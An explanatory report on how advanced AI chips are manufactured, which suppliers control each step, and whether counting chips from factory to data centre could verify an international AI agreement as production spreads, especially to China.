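# Will advanced AI chip manufacturing spread beyond today's few suppliers, and could chips still be counted if it does?

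## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that multiplies and adds large tables of numbers very fast. Companies train and run AI models on these chips, and the biggest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, sells the only machines that can print the finest circuits in a single pass. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the special memory that sits beside each processor. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, because so few firms can perform it that whoever controls them can watch or restrict everything downstream.

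The United States and its allies already use these chokepoints to keep advanced chips and machines out of China. Some people also want to use them to verify an international agreement on AI, by counting chips as they leave the factory. There is a draft of such a treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI. The treaty's notes describe the supply chain as fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. How long that description stays accurate depends on how difficult each step is for a newcomer.

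### Design

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its Blackwell family is a fair example. People use "chip" to mean the whole package. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a Blackwell package holds two large logic dies (single pieces of silicon that do the computing) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and feed it to the dies. The dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense copper wiring.

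Nvidia's main American rivals are AMD, Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, Google develops its TPU chips with Broadcom, and Amazon gets help on its Trainium chips from Marvell and Alchip. Huawei leads in China. Engineers at all these companies lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. The finished design becomes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip.

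Nvidia and its American rivals own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that makes chips for other companies in a fabrication plant, or fab. Foundries offer a choice of process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with names such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". A smaller number means smaller transistors and more of them per square millimetre, but the name no longer corresponds to any physical length. Epoch AI gives the density of N3P, a 3 nm node at TSMC, as about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about 4,500 square nanometres per transistor, the area of a square about 67 nm on a side.

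AI chips do not always use the newest node. Nvidia's Hopper and its successor Blackwell use versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, as do Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2, according to Epoch AI. AMD's MI350, Google's TPUv7 and Blackwell's successor, Rubin, use 3 nm.

### Lithography

A fab builds a chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography scanner then shines light through the mask (or, in the newest machines, reflects light off it) to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto the resist, one patch of the wafer at a time. A developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and the pattern that remains guides the tools that follow. A modern processor needs dozens of layers, and the wafer spends around three months in the fab.

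The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, the width of one line in a regular pattern of equal lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, chiefly the quality of the resist and the adjustments engineers make to the mask and the illumination. For a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25.

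Two kinds of scanner matter for AI chips. Immersion DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light at 193 nm and hold a film of water between lens and wafer. The water bends light more strongly than air does, which lifts the numerical aperture to 1.35, where a lens in air could not pass 1. EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm. With typical values of k1 the formula gives:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
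- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

The wavelength drops by a factor of fourteen but the half-pitch by only a factor of three, mostly because the numerical aperture is also smaller. Every material absorbs EUV light, even air, so an EUV scanner has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light. ASML's latest model, "high-NA" EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55, which at the same k1 would bring the half-pitch down to about 8 nm. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* gives the machine's price as $350 million.

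The lithography market is more concentrated for advanced machines than it is overall. Across all types, Dutch firms had 79% of sales in 2024 and Japanese firms 17%, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. That total includes simple machines for older chips, where the Japanese makers Nikon and Canon still compete. In immersion DUV alone, ASML had 98.7% of the market in 2024 and Nikon had the other 1.3%, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which uses the same underlying data. In EUV, ASML has no competitor. China's best-established scanner maker, SMEE, had about 4% of the market for i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and are used to make older chips.

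ASML's control over EUV scanners depends partly on its suppliers. It buys from about 5,100 companies and has no second source for certain parts, such as the optics from Zeiss in Germany. A government that wanted to block or copy an EUV scanner would have to take those suppliers into account too.

### Multipatterning

A fab without EUV can still print features finer than 40 nm by multipatterning, which means building up one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, engineers divide the pattern between two masks, with neighbouring lines on different masks. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps.

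Another version needs fewer exposures. The fab prints lines at twice the intended spacing, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film off the horizontal surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of the lines. It then dissolves the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, at half the original spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. An immersion scanner prints lines that repeat every 80 nm (a 40 nm line and a 40 nm gap), so one round gives a repeat of 40 nm and two rounds give 20 nm. On TSMC's 7 nm node, the finest metal wires repeat every 40 nm and the transistors' silicon fins every 30 nm, so the wires need one round and the fins need two.

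Multipatterning considerably narrows the gap between immersion DUV and EUV machines, which is why TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, can list immersion DUV as serving nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. However, the technique adds processing steps in the fab.

Every additional pass needs its own deposition and etching, and often its own exposure. A scanner that exposes each layer three times finishes a third as many layers in a day, so the fab needs three scanners to do the work of one. The passes also have to line up. If the second set of lines lands three nanometres to the left, the gaps on one side narrow and those on the other widen, and some of the wires will touch or fail. Each pass also adds another chance of dust or a faulty film. As a hypothetical example, if a design has ten layers that each need one pass with EUV but three with immersion DUV, and every pass ruins 1%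 of the dies, the twenty additional passes would destroy about 18% of the output (0.99 to the twentieth power is 0.82). Epoch AI expects these penalties in throughput, cost and process risk to grow as a fab pushes DUV to denser nodes.

Fabs that own EUV scanners also keep their DUV machines, because only the finest layers of a chip need EUV and the rest are cheaper to print with DUV. A maker of advanced chips therefore needs immersion DUV even if it has EUV.

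### Etching, deposition and polishing

After the scanner, other tools turn the pattern in the resist into a structure. Etching machines cut the pattern into the material below, usually with an electrically charged gas. Deposition machines lay down films of metal or insulator, one layer of atoms at a time for the most demanding steps. Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times so that each new layer has a level surface. According to CSET, these markets were divided as follows in 2024.

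| Tool | Share of world sales in 2024, by home country of the maker |
|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Polishing | United States 60% |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | United States 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% |

The largest sellers counted in these percentages are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. KLA, also American, leads in instruments that measure wafers and detect defects. These four companies and ASML were the top five suppliers in a market of $136.2 billion in 2025, of which ASML had $27.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

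American companies hold a larger share of some of these markets than the US government's attention to ASML might suggest. But a buyer who loses access to Lam can in principle turn to Tokyo Electron, or to the Chinese firms NAURA and AMEC, which each had around 5% of the dry etching market. ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners. Chinese firms sell very little in some narrower segments, with less than 1% of sales in atomic layer deposition, which adds material one atomic layer at a time.

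Market shares are a rough guide to who controls each step. They rely on revenue that the companies report themselves, and they measure sales, which may not reflect who can make the best tool. ETO, the CSET project that publishes the data, warns that the figures also go by the nationality of the parent company. An "American" machine may be made in Singapore or Malaysia, where another government has some control over it.

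### Yield

Some of the dies on a finished wafer do not work. Yield is the share that do, and for AI chips it matters more than for most products, because their dies are so large. If defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones, a die of area A catches on average A × D of them, where D is the number of defects per unit of area. The chance that it catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

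If a wafer has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 665 mm² die will have 1.33 defects on average, and about 26% of such dies will have none and work. A 400 mm² die will have 0.8 defects on average, for a yield of about 45%. These are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, and the later Ascend 950, respectively. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. Ignoring losses at the wafer's edge, a wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies, of which 28 would work, or about 177 of the smaller ones, of which 79 would work. The smaller dies therefore give 70% more working silicon by area from the same wafer.

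Epoch AI calculates that if a 137 mm² phone processor die yields 70%, an 800 mm² die would yield only 12% at the same defect density. A fab may therefore make millions of working phone chips and still be unable to make large AI dies at an affordable cost. Reducing defects helps the larger die most. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the 665 mm² die's yield nearly doubles to 51%, while the 400 mm² die's yield rises from 45% to 67%.

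The formula underestimates the yield of real products. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scatter would. Designers also include spare parts. Nvidia's H100, the Hopper chip that it began to ship in 2022, has 144 blocks of arithmetic units on the die, and the main version is sold with 132 of them switched on, so a die can still be sold if a defect falls in one of the other twelve. Larger dies are still at a disadvantage. Spare parts also make published yield figures hard to compare, since one company may count a partly working die as good and another may not.

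### The foundries

TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Other figures for TSMC's share vary widely, mostly because they use different totals. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* gives it 68% of the open foundry market in 2025 but only about 32% of all chip manufacturing, which includes companies that make chips for themselves. Cambou (2026) notes in *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* that a share of "more than 90% of advanced chips" is also widely quoted.

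The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI chips, and it is about right. TSMC makes the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon on its 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. Those two nodes brought in 61% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). Production is also physically concentrated, with probably two or three plants running the 5 nm node, according to the notes to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

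Intel and Samsung can also make leading-edge chips. Both had products from 2 nm-class processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung has also won orders for some AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. But neither company produces on TSMC's scale, and Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* finds no other foundry with competitive volume at the same nodes. An inspector who watched only TSMC would see nearly all of today's AI processors, but companies in South Korea and the United States are already able to make them.

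### Memory, packaging and testing

A logic die is of little use without memory close by. Memory makers supply the HBM stacks as finished parts, which must then be joined to the logic dies through thousands of tiny connections. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires that dense. TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the dies and stacks together on the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a base that plugs into the board. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint for this reason.

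Packaging also lets a chip exceed the size limit on a single die. A scanner can expose only about 850 mm² at once, so no logic die can be larger than that. Nvidia's Blackwell puts two nearly full-size dies side by side. The fab tests dies on the wafer and can discard bad ones before assembly, so a defect in one die need not spoil the pair. But a failure during packaging wastes good dies and expensive memory.

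Ordinary packaging is much less concentrated. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States are the biggest specialists, and CSET counts four Chinese firms among the top ten by revenue in 2024. DISCO in Japan makes machines that thin and cut wafers for packaging, while EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands make bonding machines. Epoch AI estimates that packaging and HBM limited the world's output of AI chips in 2025 more than the supply of logic dies did. By April 2026, logic dies were also in short supply. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes large technology companies competing for 3 nm wafers and a CoWoS shortage that had spread to production equipment and packaging materials.

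Finally, the manufacturer tests the complete package under power and sorts it by speed and by how many of its blocks work. Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States dominate the market for testers of complex processors. Chinese makers had only 5% of that market in 2024, although they had 69% of the market for testers of much simpler components. A package that passes goes onto a board, then into a server in a data centre.

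### H100-equivalents

The number of packages is a poor measure of computing power because the newest chips do many times the work of older ones. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. For older chips that cannot calculate in FP8, such as the Ascend 910C, Epoch AI compares speeds in the 16-bit format, where the H100 reaches 989 trillion.

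The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, the network between chips and software quality, any of which may determine how much of the peak speed a user gets. Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell chip, is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at arithmetic in a still shorter format, FP4, but moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. Huawei also sells the 950PR, a version of the 950DT with cheaper memory. The two have identical computing dies and so count as the same number of H100-equivalents, but the 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second from its memory and the 950PR only 1.6.

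## How counting chips could verify an AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, each would want evidence that the other was not secretly exceeding the limit. An outsider can see very little of a training run, but a large one needs thousands of chips, which someone has to manufacture, ship and install. Chip accounting means verifying an agreement by tracking AI chips from production to data centre and reconciling the totals.

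*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that declared chips do what their owners claim from checking that nobody has large numbers of undeclared chips. Counting chips helps mainly with the second task. Once inspectors have found a chip, they still need another way to learn what it is computing.

### The balance

For each country and each period, inspectors would fill in one equation:

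opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction = expected closing stock

They would then count the chips they can find. If they find fewer than expected, some are missing. If they find more, either an earlier figure was wrong or the country has an undeclared source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, accounts for uranium and plutonium in much the same way.

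Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, provides a real example. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors after its founding in 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, or about 50,000 fewer. This gap does not show where the missing chips went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the case in an estimate of chip smuggling, and its model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

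The entry for destruction needs strict rules, because a country could declare working chips broken and move them somewhere else. The most detailed rules come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents another version of the draft treaty introduced earlier. Under Article V of this version, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

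### Where inspectors would count

Inspectors could start by counting chipmaking equipment, before any chips are made. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests tracking EUV scanners to identify the fabs that could make advanced chips. The number of scanners also limits how many chips those fabs can make. For example, a hypothetical scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time would make about 1.05 million exposures a year, enough for about 52,500 wafers if each needs 20 EUV exposures. This gives only a loose upper limit on AI chips, because the same scanners also print phone processors. Tracking only EUV scanners would also miss any fab that makes AI chips with immersion DUV scanners and multipatterning, so inspectors would have to track those scanners too.

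The next thing to count is wafers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that each fab has the capacity it claims and reports everything it makes. They estimate that fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors can count wafers exactly, but the number of working dies on them depends on yield.

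At the memory makers' factories, inspectors can count finished HBM stacks and do not have to estimate anything from yield.

The finished package is the first object in the production chain that is recognisably an AI chip, and inspectors can register each one individually. Harack and colleagues discuss identifying each chip by a secret key stored inside it, if the key is secure enough. They also mention the much simpler option of sticking glitter on the chip and photographing the pattern.

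Scher and Thiergart propose a chain of custody for shipments, in which every firm that handles a component documents its transfer and storage. Article V of the MIRI draft would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moves an AI chip and let inspectors watch the move. Each international shipment should then appear twice in the records, as one country's export and another's import.

At the data centre, inspectors compare the chips in the racks with the register. Harack and colleagues point out that the world already has millions of AI chips, too many to inspect them all frequently. Inspectors can check a random sample instead. If 1% of the registered chips at a site are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (the chance of including none is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 0.05). Inspectors would probably have to go in person, at least at high-risk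 sites. Remote video tours are cheaper, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. However large the sample, it can reveal that a registered chip is missing, but not that an unregistered one exists somewhere else. To detect unregistered chips, inspectors depend on the counts made during production.

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor the manufacture of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, and track each chip through to installation in a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the consent of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are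 stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab could go on making chips long after its owner had left the agreement. The council could also cap annual production. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

### A year of wafers

Suppose a fab finishes 100,000 wafers of AI processors in a year. Each wafer has room for 62 dies, which is about right for dies the size of the H100's, so the fab prints 6.2 million. At a yield of 60%, 3.72 million of them work and can go into packages. Inspectors who count every wafer but know the yield only to within 2 percentage points could be off by 124,000 working dies in either direction (6.2 million × 0.02).

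That 3.3% of the output would provide a lot of computing power. A Blackwell package holds two dies, so 124,000 dies would make 62,000 packages. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total would be about 155,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the multiplications and additions that a chip performs. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 155,000 H100s would reach that limit in about two hours. The draft's limit is deliberately low, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model. An agreement with a higher limit could tolerate a larger error.

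Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by counting HBM stacks. Each package contains eight stacks, so the 62,000 hidden packages would need 496,000. The fab's expected output of 1.86 million packages uses 14.88 million. If inspectors know the number of stacks to within 0.5%, at most about 74,000 could be missing, enough for 9,300 packages. This cuts the possible diversion by 85%, although the inspectors know no more about the yield than before.

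Counting packages also helps inspectors account for every die the fab prints, since each must end up in a package, in storage or in the scrap. If inspectors count the packages and the stored dies, and watch the destruction of the scrap, the three figures should add up to 6.2 million, whatever the yield. However, the scrap would include about 2.5 million dies, and a fab that wanted to cheat could record good dies as bad ones.

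The check on memory fails if a secret packaging line can get stacks elsewhere, such as from stock made before the agreement. The line might also make its supply last longer by putting fewer stacks in each package and accepting a slower chip. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Huawei has relied mainly on HBM that it stockpiled from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK Hynix. The opening inventory therefore has to include loose stacks and dies as well as finished chips.

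### The argument for chip accounting

The case for verifying an agreement this way depends on five premises:

1. Large-scale AI needs specialised chips.
2. Few plants can make those chips.
3. Inspectors know which plants they are.
4. The countries that host the plants admit inspectors.
5. Inspectors can find the chips that already exist.

If all five premises are true, nobody can build up a large secret stock of chips. On the second premise, Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. A second chip industry outside the agreement would make chips that would not be counted. The following sections examine how long the number of plants will stay small. The other premises raise separate problems.

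Nearly all large AI projects now run on specialised chips called data-centre accelerators, but no sharp line separates these from other chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that someone could pool large numbers of gaming cards, although they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster that could be used for AI and has more computing power than 16 H100s, whatever type of chip it uses.

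A more serious problem is that the same result takes fewer chips each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient annually, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A number of uncounted chips that is harmless when an agreement begins could be enough for a dangerous project a few years later. The MIRI draft would restrict chips and also research on better algorithms. Without the research restriction, or if it failed, the count would have to become more exact every year.

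**Known plants.** An advanced fab is too big to overlook, and its suppliers know where it is, but inspectors also need to know what leaves it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes two SMIC fabs joined by an automated track that carries wafers between them. In practice they are one plant, but US regulators treat them as two and have blacklisted the one that works on AI chips. An inspector who counted only the wafers leaving one building could miss those leaving the other.

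Customers can also deceive a fab. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies that hid the real customer, even though the locations of TSMC's fabs were known. Fabs have also had trouble telling when a customer understates a design's performance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how the US government responded by seeking direct information instead of relying on the customer's word. Inspectors would likewise have to examine the designs directly.

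**Access.** Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. Checks at the gate would not work for chips, so inspectors would need to be inside the fab. A wafer is less than a millimetre thick, so the 124,000 uncertain dies in the example above would take up about 80 litres, roughly the volume of a large suitcase.

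Chipmakers would strongly resist inspections. Harack and colleagues expect that TSMC, Nvidia and their governments would see any joint verification of advanced chip production as a threat to trade secrets, and possibly to military security. The researchers are mainly concerned with proving that a chip contains no hidden circuits, and they know of no way to do this without damaging the chip. Counting is less demanding because inspectors only have to tell an AI die from a phone die, which they could probably do by cutting open a few samples from each batch. But they would still see how many wafers a fab starts and how many dies fail, which its competitors would like to know.

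Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty, because most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. This suggests inspectors could gain access with enough political pressure, but no chipmaking country has yet agreed to admit them.

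### Chips made before the agreement

The number of chips that exist when the agreement starts is probably the least reliable figure in the count. Scher and Thiergart know of no central register of the millions of AI chips already in use. Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-H100 limit. Inspectors would check these declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers, as well as satellite images, electricity data and interviews.

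These methods work best on big sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under their timetable, inspectors would locate all clusters above 10,000 on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Locating the smallest clusters that the agreement covers would take two years.

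A government that wanted to cheat could divide its chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 megawatts. Twenty sites of that size could train a model together. They think a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than training in one place. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper recommends the same. But tracking does not help with chips that left the factory years ago.

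Smuggling gives some idea of how large the error could be. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than eight times the 155,000 in the wafer example, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%. According to CNAS (2025), sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records for diverted chips and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

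However, smuggling moves chips without changing how many exist. Most of these chips came from a few known plants, and Nvidia should know how many it sold. Inspectors with complete sales records could estimate how many chips were missing, even if they could not find them.

Whether that is good enough depends on the agreement. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a country's chips. They say that how much rivals should worry about the other 20% depends on the political reasons for the agreement. A gap of that size might be tolerable if the aim is to keep two countries roughly level, but it would be far too large under a limit as low as the one in the MIRI draft.

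The error in the initial count of chips should shrink over time, because hidden chips fail or become obsolete within several years and their owner cannot replace them if inspectors are counting all new production. A hidden or uninspected fab is a more lasting problem because it can keep adding uncounted chips for as long as it runs.

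## The difference between domestic, independent, unmonitored and secret production

People who say that advanced chipmaking is spreading may mean any of four things:

- Domestic production takes place on a state's own soil, whoever owns the plant and wherever its machines come from.
- Independent production is production that no outside state can stop by withholding tools, parts, materials or service.
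- Unmonitored production is production whose output an agreement's inspectors cannot examine, whether or not they know about the plant.
- Secret production is production that outsiders do not know exists.

These four kinds of production are easy to confuse in arguments about verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) agree with Scher and colleagues that a secret chip supply chain is unlikely, and they expect covert fabs for frontier AI chips to stay infeasible in the coming years. They are probably right, but production could also go unmonitored without being secret if a country built its supply chain openly and then refused to let inspectors in.

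Secret production is always unmonitored, because inspectors cannot visit a plant they do not know exists. Apart from that, production can be independent, secret or unmonitored without being either of the other two. The United States and the Soviet Union built their missiles independently of each other, so neither could cut off the other's supply, but in several treaties they agreed to declare their weapons and let the other side's inspectors check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest of these inspection systems.

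No international inspectors count the chips made in SMIC's advanced fabs, but the fabs are publicly known and depend on Dutch scanners. A secret project can also depend on foreign parts. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen worked under false names on a prototype EUV scanner. They built it partly from salvaged ASML parts and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

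Baker describes three routes to secret chip production: an undeclared fab, hidden machines inside a declared fab, and a declared fab that reports less than it makes. A fab using either of the last two might admit inspectors every week and still make chips that they never count.

### Six cases

The table applies the four properties to six cases. For the plants in Arizona and Japan, it assumes that the host country has joined an agreement and admits inspectors. The two fully Chinese plants are hypothetical.

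| Case | Domestic? | Can outsiders stop it? | Can inspectors count the output? | Do outsiders know about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC plant in Arizona | Yes, for the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese foundry that buys EUV scanners | Yes, for Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SMIC plant running ASML scanners | Yes, for China | Yes, after a delay | No | Yes |
| Huawei chip with foreign dies and memory | Only in part | Yes | Only the foreign parts | Yes |
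| Fully Chinese plant that admits inspectors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully Chinese plant that refuses them | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A TSMC plant in Arizona makes the United States less exposed to a war over Taiwan, but the Dutch government could eventually stop the plant by withholding scanners and spare parts. The same is true of a new Japanese foundry. The dependence is mutual, since American and Japanese firms sell most of the world's etching and deposition machines. By the definition above, no country today has independent production of leading AI chips.

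The SMIC plant shows that independence is partly a question of how long a plant could run without foreign supplies. SMIC already owns its scanners, so they would keep running after a ban on new sales. A ban on servicing, spare parts or photoresist would stop them, but only as machines broke down and stocks ran out, so a plant with two years of supplies in storage is independent for two years. Chinese-made scanners would remove one of these dependencies but leave others. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). AI Futures Project likewise argues that a Chinese EUV scanner that needs Japanese photoresist is still vulnerable to export controls.

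Huawei's Ascend 910C was a Chinese-designed and Chinese-branded chip, but Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The sale of a "Chinese" AI chip is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese factories can make. Inspectors at the foreign factories could have counted these parts as they were made, but might not have known that Huawei was the buyer.

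The two fully Chinese plants could have identical machines and make identical chips. They pose the same problem for a government that wants to deny China computing power, because it can cut off neither. But an inspector can enter the open plant's output in the balance like any other production figure, and would have to estimate the closed plant's output from signs such as the size of the building and its electricity use.

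### Which property matters to which policy

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several measures for chip manufacturing, including restricting equipment and materials, inspecting fabs, and watching for new fabs being built. Restricting equipment works only while a country's chip industry depends on foreign suppliers. Inspection works even if the industry is independent, as long as the government admits inspectors. Watching for construction is meant to detect secret plants. Whether production is domestic matters mainly because it determines which government can order a plant to admit inspectors.

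Koopmanschap and Barten rely on two of these properties. Like the MIRI draft, they would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, and they think the concentrated supply chain makes this feasible. That is persuasive for a fab that depends on today's suppliers. But if a fully Chinese plant refused inspectors, other countries could not halt it by withholding anything. They would have to persuade or threaten China into closing it.

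Independence therefore affects the count indirectly, by removing a source of pressure. While a country needs foreign machines, the sellers' governments can make inspection a condition of sale. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme is a precedent. Baker describes how it required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. If imports of scanners and their parts needed similar approval, inspectors would also learn where new machines were going. Once a country could make its own scanners, it would admit inspectors only if it wanted the agreement for other reasons, as the Soviet Union did.

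Foreign suppliers also make secret plants easier to find, because they keep records of what they sold and send engineers to service it. A secret plant with domestic machines would leave no such trail abroad. Inspections at known sites would not necessarily reveal it either. Baker notes that the IAEA's older safeguards focused on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and in three of those countries the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about chips. They think international rules and protection for whistleblowers may be enough to detect a covert supply chain, because building one looks so difficult.

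### Four stages of technical progress

How close a country is to independent production depends on how well its machines work, and here too people use the same words for different things. A new chipmaking technology goes through roughly four stages:

1. A working prototype performs the basic function, such as producing EUV light and projecting a pattern.
2. The machine makes its first usable chips.
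3. Fabs use it for volume production at a tolerable cost.
4. It reaches parity with the leader's machines in quality, speed and price.

These stages can be many years apart. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019. AI Futures Project notes that one could have called ASML's EUV machines "pre-commercial" at any time from 2006 to 2019. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. Such tools could be anywhere from one to thirteen years from commercial use, judging by ASML's history.

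Throughput is a large part of the difference between making a few chips and making millions. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* discusses Xizhi, a Chinese machine that draws patterns with an electron beam. It is useful for prototypes but unsuitable for high-volume production, which needs speed as well as precision.

The third stage matters most for chip accounting because that is when the number of chips becomes large. The tolerable cost depends on who is paying. A company needs to make a profit eventually, while a government might pay several times the market price for chips it could not buy elsewhere. Even a fab with old machines and poor yields could make enough chips to break an agreement with a low limit.

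### Headlines

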